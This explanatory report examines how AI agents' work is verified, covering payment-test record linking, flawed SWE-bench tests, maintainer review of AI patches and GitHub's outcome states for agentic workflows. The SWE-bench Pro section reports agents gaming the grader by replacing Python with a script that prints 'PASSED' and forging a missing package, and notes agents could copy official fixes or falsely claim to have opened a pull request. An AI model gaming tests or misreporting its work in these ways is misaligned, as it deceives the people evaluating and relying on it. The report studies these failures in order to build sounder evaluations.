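*E*(*q*) = { unused *p* : *k*(*p*) = *k*(*q*) and *t*(*p*) < *t*(*q*) }

Here *k* is the identifier and *t* the time. The program links *q* to the latest record in this set and can't use that record again at that stage. If the set is empty, *q* stays unlinked. In the example, if the program processes the requests in time order, it links request 1 to touch B and request 2 to touch A. The claim about B fails and the claim about A passes. The program reads amounts and results only after making the links, so it can't choose a record because the record looks successful.

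The rule prevents one payment from counting twice, but it may still link the wrong records. A terminal that handles customers in the order they arrive would link request 1 to touch A, making B's payment the approved one. Liu and colleagues designed their rule for an experiment and don't claim that real terminals follow it. A shop would do better to give every touch its own identifier, if its equipment allows that.

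### How much the links helped

To measure the effect of linking, Liu and colleagues generated 12 artificial scenarios, each from a different random seed. Each scenario contained 128, 192 or 256 claims, with 2,304 in total. To judge a claim, the verifier had to trace the touch to the terminal's payment request, then to the server's result, then to a record connecting the order to a session, and finally to the phone's screen. Each kind of identifier had only eight possible values, so in the largest scenarios about 32 touches would share each value on average.

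GPT-5.6 Sol judged the claims twice, both times with the full records and written rules. The first time it had to work out the links itself, and the second time it received the links computed by the program. The program also judged the claims without a model. Recall is the share of claims deserving a pass that received one.

| Method | False passes among 1,532 claims | Recall among 772 claims |
|---|---|---|
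| Model with unlinked records | 160 | 76.3% |
| Model with links supplied | 5 | 99.1% |
| Program alone | 0 | 100% |

With unlinked records, the model gave about 749 passes, and more than one in five was false. In one false pass, the claim was about an expected payment of 0.31 for touch t119, which shared an identifier with touch t062. The payment for t062 had succeeded, but the payment for t119 had been declined. When given the links, the model correctly returned fail.

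The program had a lower rate of false passes than the model with unlinked records in 11 scenarios and tied in the twelfth. If neither method were better, a result this one-sided in the 11 untied scenarios would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001. The correct answers followed the same linking rule as the program, so its perfect score shows that it applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule would work in a shop.

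The two model results are more informative because the same model judged the same records, and supplying the links removed 155 of its 160 false passes. The other five were all in one scenario. Liu and colleagues later reproduced the program's verdicts on all 2,304 claims with an ordinary database query, so the links don't require unusual software. The model had no tools in this experiment, and it might have done just as well if it had been able to write and run such a query.

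### The field study

Liu and colleagues then tested their system on 40 runs with physical devices, ten in each of four workflows: basic phone operation, opening an app by touch, membership services and payment. The system judged two claims per run. GPT-5.5 extracted facts from the pictures, and a program checked which device, run and step they belonged to and gave the verdict. Two reviewers labelled the claims without seeing the system's answers. They agreed on 79 of the 80 claims, and a third review settled the other.

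The system judged 76 of the 80 claims correctly (95%). It passed all 27 claims that deserved it, but it also wrongly passed three of the other 53, so one in ten of its passes was wrong.

Two of the false passes came from one membership run. A device had reported that its initialization failed, but later pictures seemed to show the expected pages. The system passed both claims, while the reviewers labelled them as blocked by the device. Both answers are defensible, because a page can be visible even though the workflow that should have led to it was blocked, and the instructions didn't fully specify which fact should decide the label.

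In the third false pass, a tool receipt had confirmed a physical touch, but the reviewers labelled the touch as blocked after a later attempt to capture evidence failed. This contradicted the study's own instruction that a later capture failure doesn't undo a confirmed touch. Correcting the label raises the system's accuracy to 96.25% and reduces its false passes to two.

The system classified all 20 payment claims correctly, but only one of them deserved a pass, while twelve were blocked and seven were uncertain. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the system can recognize successful payments. Eight payment pictures were also missing from the evidence because hiding an identifier for privacy would have covered the amount.

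The planned comparison with a model that judges the evidence directly failed because the model never received the written rules the program used. By mistake, its instructions included only a hash of those rules, a short code that cannot be turned back into the text, and told it not to infer them. The model reached 65% accuracy with two false passes.

After the correct labels were known, Liu and colleagues gave the model the full rules and the program's source code. Its accuracy rose to 96.25%, again with two false passes. This later test can't replace the planned one, but it gives no reason to prefer the program to a well-instructed model. The program's advantage in the artificial scenarios may have disappeared because a single field run contains far fewer records to mix up. Outsiders can't yet check either study because Liu and colleagues haven't released the data.

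The earlier problem with payment calls also appears in the field records. Four order queries succeeded and returned the order numbers the test had asked about, but only one order was paid and the other three were waiting for the buyer. The order number connects a reply to an order, but it doesn't connect a picture to that order unless the picture also shows the number. A success screen on the phone therefore doesn't prove that the buyer paid for this order or that the shop received the money.

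The system doesn't prove when a picture was taken, either. It checks that the picture is filed under the right run and step, and a hash can show that the stored file hasn't changed. A picture left over from an earlier payment could pass both checks if somebody filed it under the current step. Ruling this out requires separate proof that the picture is current, such as a code that the test generates for each attempt and displays on the screen before taking the picture.

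## Code repairs: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

When an agent repairs a program, it is usually clear what the evidence refers to. The agent produces a patch, a file that lists changes to the code, and a verifier can apply it to a copy of the program and run tests. Wrong verdicts come mostly from the tests, which may require something the agent wasn't asked to do or check only part of what it was asked to do. Maintainers may also reject a patch for reasons that no test covers.

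Researchers have studied these errors most closely on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bug reports. OpenAI had engineers examine the benchmark's tests, and METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers whether they would accept the patches that passed.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an *issue*. A developer responds with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it. From about 90,000 pull requests, Jimenez and colleagues kept 2,294 that were merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the changed tests.

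Two groups of tests decide the verdict:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in place. They check whether the patch solves the reported problem.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

Every task in the benchmark has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 more tests that check existing behavior. The benchmark has no "unknown" verdict, and a patch succeeds only if it passes all of its task's tests. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a partial fix therefore counts the same as no valid patch.

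*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task where this rule goes wrong. In Django, a framework for building websites, a date field crashed when somebody submitted a very large year. The task was to stop the crash, but the issue didn't specify what the field should return instead. The benchmark judges every patch with a fail-to-pass test that the developer wrote to confirm one particular fix. The test accepts only the text "0-0-0", which is what that fix returns. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

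In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. The following year OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 that had no major problems as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the agents' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark.

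### What OpenAI's audits found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. At least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had material flaws in the tests or the description.

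In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of the developer's implementation. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

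These flaws mainly cause false fails. The audit sampled tasks that a model often fails, so it was unlikely to find many false passes. Tasks with weak tests are easy to pass and would seldom have been included.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and added written requirements. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one, a researcher made the final judgment, and 200 were found broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were found broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the share of broken tasks as about 30%. The true share could be higher, since the 445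 unflagged tasks received neither review.

OpenAI sorts the flaws into four kinds, which lead to different errors:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the task doesn't state | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The task omits a requirement that the tests enforce and the agent can't reasonably infer | False fail |
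| Misleading prompt | The task points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False pass |

A misleading prompt can cause either error. An agent that follows the instructions fails, while one that ignores them and guesses what the tests expect passes without doing what the task asked.

The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Engineers named them as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review for 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Low-coverage tests can let wrong patches pass, and these false passes are harder to spot than false fails because they look like any other success.

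Agents can also pass tasks that OpenAI calls broken. The best score on Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and in others the agent may have guessed or remembered an unstated detail. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

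### Repairing the tasks

If the audits were right about false fails, agents should start passing once somebody fixes the instructions. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89.

In one repaired task, the agent must list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agent configurations used the folder name "Sample.app", as the instructions required. The test expected "Sample", because the developer's fix removes ".app". None of the configurations tried on the original task solved it. After Dan and colleagues added the missing rule to the instructions, without changing the test, all five systems in their comparison solved the task.

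One of the discarded tasks has the opposite flaw. The task is to add a cache, which stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

The count of 480 repaired or discarded tasks is not comparable with OpenAI's count of 249 broken ones, because 228 of the repaired tasks had problems in the grading setup or the environment, not in what the tests required. Such defects can still change verdicts. For example, many correct patches update a sample file that the hidden tests also change, and the old grader couldn't apply its own changes on top of the agent's. It marked 44 runs by two models as failed because of edits to such files.

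Dan and colleagues also had a good way to check whether a repaired task was fair. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix, wrote a solution from the edited instructions alone. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution shows that a competent person can pass by following the instructions, although another might still make a reasonable choice that the tests reject.

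On the 642 remaining tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4%. The rise from 80.3% comes partly from newer models and the removal of the discarded tasks, not only from the repairs.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

While the audits compare the tests with the written task, METR (2026) compared the tests with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

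Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their project made years ago. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, but still saw value in the rest, rating the human patches on average as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore treats 68%, not 100%, as full marks. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because, as METR notes, every human patch passes the tests. If the same model passed the tests on 75% of tasks (an invented figure), the gap between its test score and its merge score would be 41 points before the adjustment and 25 after it.

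Across the five models, the gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate averaged 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

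The published standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the 24.2-point gap, because METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline rests on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 81%. By a rough calculation, that alone could put the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points, which would still be large.

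The gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the project is harder for AI or the reviewer was stricter.

### Why the maintainers said no

METR asked for a main reason whenever a maintainer rejected a patch:

- *Core functionality*: the patch doesn't properly resolve the issue, or has bugs.
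- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- *Code quality*: the patch is needlessly long, for instance, or ignores the project's standards.

Only the first two show that the tests passed a patch that should have failed by their own standard. A badly written patch can fix the reported bug completely, and no test in SWE-bench is meant to measure style. But maintainers have to work with the code after it is merged, so they can reasonably reject a patch for poor quality even if it fixes the bug.

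Both kinds of rejection were common, and the mix changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This reduced the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the gap came from patches that needed only a little more work. The rest came from patches with more serious problems.

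METR gives several reasons not to read the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review, so METR was comparing AI first drafts with human final versions. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

The reviews also differed from normal ones. Projects usually run automated checks (continuous integration) on every proposed change, but METR couldn't keep these running on old versions of the code. It told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to ignore missing new tests, which favored the AI patches. But some maintainers may have recognized the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the baseline of 68% is too high and the adjusted gap too large.

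The newest model in the study dates from late 2025. The gap may have narrowed since then, but METR's data aren't enough to tell. Maintainer scores rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this difference was only weakly significant and shrank when METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model when it was released.

### Why METR found few false fails and OpenAI found many

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 such patches from 27 issues. They would have merged a patch for only one of the issues (3.7%). This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding of serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited in the same benchmark.

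OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are concentrated in such tasks. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a sample chosen this way can't give a rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of Verified, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. An earlier estimate, from Brand and Denain (2025) in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, was lower. They inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated a rate of 5 to 10% for the whole benchmark.

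METR's models were also weaker than today's, and a weak agent fails mostly for ordinary reasons. Suppose that 420 of 500 tasks have sound tests and 80 have tests that reject every correct patch except the developer's own:

| Invented example | Agent that writes a correct patch for 50% of tasks | Agent that writes a correct patch for 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 420 sound tasks | 210 | 21 |
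| Failures on the 80 flawed tasks | 80 | 80 |
| Correct patches among these failures | 40 | 76 |
| Share of failures that are false | 14% | 75% |

The tests are the same in both columns, but a fail from the stronger agent is much more likely to be the tests' fault.

The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a particular patch that had failed. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, or it may be functionally correct but fall short on quality. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, so they would have rejected some correct AI patches too.

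Chance may also have played a part. Even if the sample had been random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. METR's sample wasn't random, since the 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check.

Aggarwal and Hu's results fit this explanation. They gave two language models the issue and tests for each Verified task, and flagged the task if both models classified the tests as rejecting some reasonable correct fix. Among tasks already known to be fair or unfair, this method flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged share ranged only from 20% to 31% across the larger projects, so METR's choice of projects probably explains little of the disagreement.

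Flagged tasks might have a low success rate because they are harder, rather than because their tests are unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the test requirements that each issue didn't specify, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed the loosened tests.

That figure is an upper limit on the false fails among these patches, since a looser test also lets through some wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected had missed a related case that the original test covered. The model that edited the tests was also one of the two judges, so the judging and editing aren't independent.

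METR's assumption had little effect on its results, which barely changed when METR corrected for the one case in 27. The assumption would be riskier in a study of current agents, so anyone who repeats the experiment with them should also send the maintainers a random sample of the patches that failed.

### What a passing test suite establishes

If a patch passes its tests, the changed program gave the expected results on the tested inputs, in that version and environment. This is better evidence than an agent's claim that it finished or a tool receipt, because it comes from running the program itself. Anyone with the same code and tests can repeat the check.

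Passing the tests is good evidence only if the agent couldn't influence the grading. The original SWE-bench Pro ran its tests in the same container (an isolated computing environment) that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could leave the code untouched, replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED", and get full marks. Their version applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there. By grading a second time this way, they caught several agents that had forged a missing software package outside the patch.

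*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that agents could find official fixes in the project history that came with SWE-bench Pro tasks. Whether an agent copied its patch from that history matters more for measuring the agent's skill than for judging the patch.

A patch can pass the tests without cheating and still be faulty, because the tests may not cover every part of the program that the fix affects. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django involving escaping, the replacement of characters that have a special meaning in web pages. One patch changes the escaping function correctly but omits a change that the code for processing web addresses then needs. It passes because the tests cover only the escaping function's output.

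The project may also have tests that the benchmark never runs. Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in files that the developer's pull request changed. Wu and colleagues report that the PatchDiff study ran all the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed, and found that 68 (7.8%) were wrong. A company with its own test suite can avoid this kind of false pass by running the whole suite.

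PatchDiff also searched for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developer's fix, and found them for 260 of the 877 patches. A difference alone doesn't show that a patch is wrong, since two good fixes can treat an unspecified case differently. When the researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The verdict on those 51 is unknown until someone who knows what the program should do decides. Extra tests written by AI reject even more patches, but *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) found that some of these tests also require unstated details of the official fix.

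Tests can't show whether code is clear enough for the next developer to work with, or whether the change belongs in the project. Maintainers judge both, and they can be wrong too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that merged pull requests by agents had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix compared with merged pull requests by humans.

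## Repository automation: checking later whether the work was kept

METR had to recruit maintainers to find out whether they would merge an agent's patches. In a live project, maintainers make that decision anyway, sometimes weeks after the run, and the project's repository (its code, issues and pull requests) records it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs AI agents automatically in a repository, uses these records to judge the agents' work. According to GitHub's *Outcomes*, which documents this method, the result depends on the state of the repository, not on the workflow's own assessment.

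### From the agent's request to the maintainer's decision

A workflow consists of instructions for an agent and a list of actions it may request, such as opening a pull request, posting a comment or adding a label. GitHub calls these actions *safe outputs*. The agent can't carry them out itself. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, separate jobs with their own permissions execute the permitted requests.

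Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when it exports an empty table, and the report starts a workflow. The agent writes a fix and asks for a pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes how the agent records its changes in a file when it finishes, and a separate job then takes over. If the agent's last message is "I have opened a pull request", the agent can't have seen that pull request, because it doesn't exist yet. It may never exist, because some organizations' settings forbid automated pull requests. In that case, the job by default opens an issue with a link to the agent's changes, and the agent's claim would be false even though it did its own part well.

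If the job does create the pull request, the outcome is *pending* while the pull request is open. Reviewer approvals and bot comments don't change this. Once a maintainer merges the pull request, the outcome is *accepted*, and by default the merge also closes the user's issue. If a maintainer closes it without merging, the outcome is *rejected*.

An accepted outcome doesn't show that the fix passed the project's tests, because pull requests from these workflows don't start the automated checks by default. A maintainer who doesn't notice this could merge the export fix untested, so careful maintainers would want both a test result and a merge.

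### Eight states

GitHub distinguishes eight outcome states:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The project kept, merged or completed the result | A maintainer merges the pull request |
| Rejected | Somebody explicitly undid, closed or removed it | A maintainer closes the pull request without merging it |
| Pending | The result exists but has not reached a final state | The pull request is still open |
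| Ignored | The action ended without its expected effect | The agent starts another workflow, and that run ends as "skipped" |
| Lifecycle | The workflow itself closed or removed the result as part of its normal operation | A workflow posts a new weekly report and closes last week's |
| Lifecycle close | The agent asked to close an issue or pull request, a housekeeping bot closed it, and no visible person has reopened it | A bot closes an issue after months of inactivity |
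| Unknown | The available evidence cannot verify the action | The program knows only that the target exists |
| Error | A technical failure prevented the check | GitHub's servers didn't answer the query |

"Accepted" corresponds to a pass and "rejected" to a fail. "Pending", "unknown" and "error" all correspond to an unknown result, and GitHub treats them as unresolved. A pending outcome needs more time, and after an error somebody should repeat the check.

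The lifecycle states prevent routine closures from being counted as failures. A workflow that posts a report every week and closes the previous one each time will have closed 51 of its 52 reports after a year. If those closures counted as rejections, a useful workflow would appear to fail almost every time.

The summary of a run counts the unknown, error and lifecycle outcomes along with the others, so the total matches the number of actions the program evaluated. Without this rule, a workflow whose results mostly can't be verified could show a high acceptance rate based on the few that can.

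### Why the existence of an object proves so little

For some actions, GitHub's program can only check whether the action's target exists. For these, it returns "unknown" with weak evidence, never "accepted". If an action has no evaluator, the result is "unknown" with no evidence.

The caution makes sense because the target of an action often exists before the action. If an agent replies to a reviewer's comment, the comment was there before the agent started, so finding it afterwards doesn't even show that the agent replied. Similarly, finding two issues doesn't show that the agent linked them, since both would exist without the link.

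Even if the agent created the object, its existence shows only that nobody has deleted it. People often leave a useless security alert in place because deleting it takes time and effort, so a rule that treated survival as approval would count useless alerts as successes.

GitHub's rules used to be looser. In an older copy of GitHub's *Outcomes*, eight types of action counted as "accepted" if their target existed. In the current version, six of these return "unknown", one has no rule yet, and one, starting another workflow, counts as accepted only if the run completed successfully.

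Other rules also became stricter. When an agent requested a reviewer, the older version counted the action as accepted if the reviewer acted, if the request remained, or if somebody removed the request, so almost any outcome qualified. The reviewer must now submit a review. When an agent added commits (saved changes) to an existing pull request, the older version counted them as accepted if the pull request was merged, even if a maintainer had discarded them first. Now the program must find those commits in the merged history. This corrects an association defect of the kind Liu and colleagues found in payment tests.

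The older version also defined "ignored" as no meaningful follow-up within an evaluation window. Under the current definitions, a comment that nobody has answered yet can stay pending. This is fairer to the agent, but some outcomes may never be settled.

### How much each acceptance rule shows

The evidence behind an "accepted" result varies a lot. One way to test a rule is to ask whether an action nobody wanted could also satisfy it. The first two columns below follow the current documentation, and the third applies this test.

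| Agent's action | Accepted if | Unwanted action that could also qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a pull request | Somebody merges it | A faulty change that a maintainer merged carelessly |
| Opens an issue | Somebody closes it as completed | A useless report that somebody closed with the wrong reason |
| Requests a reviewer | That reviewer submits a review | A request to the wrong person, who reviews it anyway |
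| Posts a comment | Somebody reacts or replies | A wrong comment that draws a complaint |
| Adds a label | The label is still there | A wrong label that nobody noticed |

A merge is strong evidence of acceptance, because someone with the authority to change the project added the agent's code to it. It is weaker evidence that the code works. If a maintainer finds a bug a week later and reverts the change, the original pull request still has the status "merged" and still satisfies the rule in the table. Checking whether the fix lasted therefore also requires searching for reverts.

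A reply to a comment is much weaker evidence, because "This is wrong, please stop posting here" counts as a reply just as "Thanks, that was the cause" does, and a thumbs-down counts as a reaction. The rule can also miss a useful comment, because a developer may read it, fix the problem and never answer. A reply shows only that somebody noticed the comment, and a person or a model would have to read the reply to learn whether the comment helped.

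Labels have the opposite problem, since they can satisfy the rule without anyone doing anything. A label that survives for a year is probably right in a busy project where people sort issues by label every day, but in a neglected project its survival is almost no evidence that it is right.

Merged pull requests have an additional measure called *zero touch*. A merge counts as zero touch if the program can read the comments, reviews and commits and finds no visible follow-up by anyone who isn't a bot. The program doesn't treat missing evidence as a lack of follow-up. A zero-touch merge could mean that the patch needed no corrections or that nobody read it closely, so for a patch to a shop's payment code, a manager might prefer to see a human review.

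The program identifies people only by their visible accounts. GitHub notes that a non-bot account may belong to someone who uses AI assistance. If a developer lets a second agent review and merge pull requests under the developer's name, the record looks the same as if a human had made the decision.

### Checking again

An outcome can change after the check, so GitHub describes each evaluation as a snapshot. The evaluation command looks up the current state of every affected object instead of reusing old classifications. A separate command, for auditing a run, reports only what the run executed. A developer who confuses the two could mistake a list of created pull requests for a list of accepted ones.

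Suppose a workflow opens an issue about an outdated software package, and somebody evaluates it four times:

| Day (invented example) | State of the issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Pending |
| 5 | Closed as completed | Accepted |
| 9 | Reopened because the update broke something | Pending |
| 20 | Closed by a maintainer as not planned | Rejected |

When GitHub's program combines saved results, it uses the latest observation of each action, so a later rejection replaces an earlier acceptance. A team that saves all four results therefore has one rejected issue. Similarly, an accepted issue that is checked ten times counts as one accepted outcome. But if the agent took two different actions on the same issue, such as opening it and adding a label, the program counts each action's outcome separately.

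Sometimes two saved results for the same action have the same timestamp but disagree, perhaps because two scripts applied different versions of the rules. If there is no later result, the program reports an error, because if it picked one of the two, the verdict might depend on which file it read first. A newer observation resolves the conflict.

GitHub doesn't repeat any of these checks automatically. If nobody runs the command after day 5, the team's report will still show the issue as accepted. A team that relies on these figures needs to schedule the checks itself.

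A program can also be notified of a decision instead of checking for it repeatedly. In a sample project from Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub sends a message whenever a pull request closes, including whether it was merged. The project counts a merge as a positive signal and any other closure as a negative one. This is simpler than GitHub's method and doesn't rely on anyone remembering to check, but with only two signals, a pull request closed for routine housekeeping is counted as a rejection.

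### How long to wait

GitHub advises developers to allow an observation period suited to the type of action, but the right length is hard to know in advance. The following figures are for a workflow that opened 20 pull requests on one day.

| Time of check (invented figures) | Merged | Closed without merge | Open | Merged, as share of all 20 | Merged, as share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
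| After 2 days | 6 | 2 | 12 | 30% | 75% |
| After 14 days | 11 | 6 | 3 | 55% | 65% |
| After 60 days | 12 | 8 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

On the second day, the same pull requests have an acceptance rate of 30% or 75%, depending on whether the total includes those still open. The 30% rate is too low because most of the decisions haven't been made yet. The 75% rate is too high in this example because maintainers merged the easy changes first and put off the doubtful ones. The two rates agree only on day 60.

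Checking labels early makes the results look better. A label counts as accepted as long as it is still there, so if the agent adds 20 labels, all 20 count as accepted a minute later. If maintainers remove three wrong ones over the next two weeks, the rate falls to 85%. An early check therefore tends to undercount accepted pull requests and overcount accepted labels, which makes a combined total hard to interpret.

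The workflow's settings can also limit the observation period. GitHub describes a workflow called jsweep that cleans up small pieces of code and proposes the changes as draft pull requests, which expire after two days. A check on the first day may find many of them pending, but by the second week they will all have been merged or closed. An expired pull request doesn't show that a maintainer disliked the change, because the maintainer may have been away for those two days. Under GitHub's definitions, this kind of automatic closure should probably count as lifecycle, not as a rejection.

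### What an accepted outcome costs

A workflow that spends less on AI may have become more efficient, or it may just be doing less useful work. To tell these apart, GitHub divides the cost by the number of accepted outcomes:

cost per accepted outcome = AI Credits used ÷ accepted outcomes

GitHub counts AI usage in AI Credits. Suppose the 20 pull requests above cost 660 credits, including the work on those that maintainers rejected. The cost per accepted outcome is 660 / 6 = 110 credits after two days, 660 / 11 = 60 after two weeks, and 660 / 12 = 55 in the end. The figure halved only because maintainers accepted more of the pull requests, since the total cost stayed the same.

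The early figures are provisional because some pull requests are still open, but we can calculate the range for each final cost. On day 2, the final cost per merged pull request could be anywhere from 660 / 18, or about 37 credits, if maintainers merge all 12 open pull requests, to 110 if they merge none. By day 14, the range is only 47 to 60. Suppose a competing workflow costs 80 credits per merged pull request and has none still open. On day 2, the manager can't tell which workflow will be cheaper. On day 14, the first is cheaper whatever maintainers decide about its last three pull requests. This calculation works because a merged pull request stays merged. With labels, the number of accepted outcomes can also fall, which would raise the cost per accepted outcome.

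GitHub omits the cost per accepted outcome if a run has no accepted outcomes, since it would have to divide by zero. For a task spread over several runs, it also omits the figure if the cost or outcome records are incomplete. Unresolved outcomes alone don't make GitHub omit the figure, so readers have to check their number separately. A ranking by cost per accepted outcome would leave out workflows that spent credits and achieved nothing, which are the ones a manager most needs to find.

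A run can also succeed without producing anything. In one run that GitHub describes, jsweep finished without errors and opened no pull request, which is the intended result when a file isn't worth changing. The run still used credits and added no accepted outcome, so a workflow that got a trivial change merged each time might look better by this measure alone.

Cost per accepted outcome is easily distorted when a run takes several kinds of action. Suppose a run costs 40 credits, opens one pull request with a repair, and adds three labels. A maintainer rejects the pull request, but the labels stay. The cost per accepted outcome is then about 13 credits, which looks low even though the repair failed. GitHub doesn't rank accepted outcomes by importance, and it advises comparing only workflows that produce the same kind of output, over many runs.

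The calculation doesn't include the time people spend reviewing the work. GitHub's *Measuring Impact* warns that a workflow can look efficient on its own while reducing the value of the whole system, for example when two workflows make competing suggestions on the same pull request and a maintainer has to read both. It recommends checking for duplicates across workflows and looking at the cost of each unique accepted outcome. It also advises against combining cost and outcomes into a single score, partly because cost estimates are available early, while a comment may not get a response until days later.

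GitHub says that the outcome states don't estimate the full business value of a workflow or replace human judgment on nuanced questions of quality. For example, a maintainer might merge the export fix, leave it untouched for a year and never hear another complaint because the only user who exported empty tables had already switched to another program.

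## Paid projects and shipped software: evidence from clients and users

A merged pull request shows that a maintainer wanted a change, but not that anybody outside the project benefited from it. For more direct evidence of the outcome for users, some researchers ask professionals to judge an agent's work as a paying client would. Others follow the work into a company's products, or count how many people use the resulting software. Methods that get closer to the user give researchers less information about any single run.

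### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as product designs, games and architectural plans. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. Each freelancer supplied the written brief, the input files and the finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

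The agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

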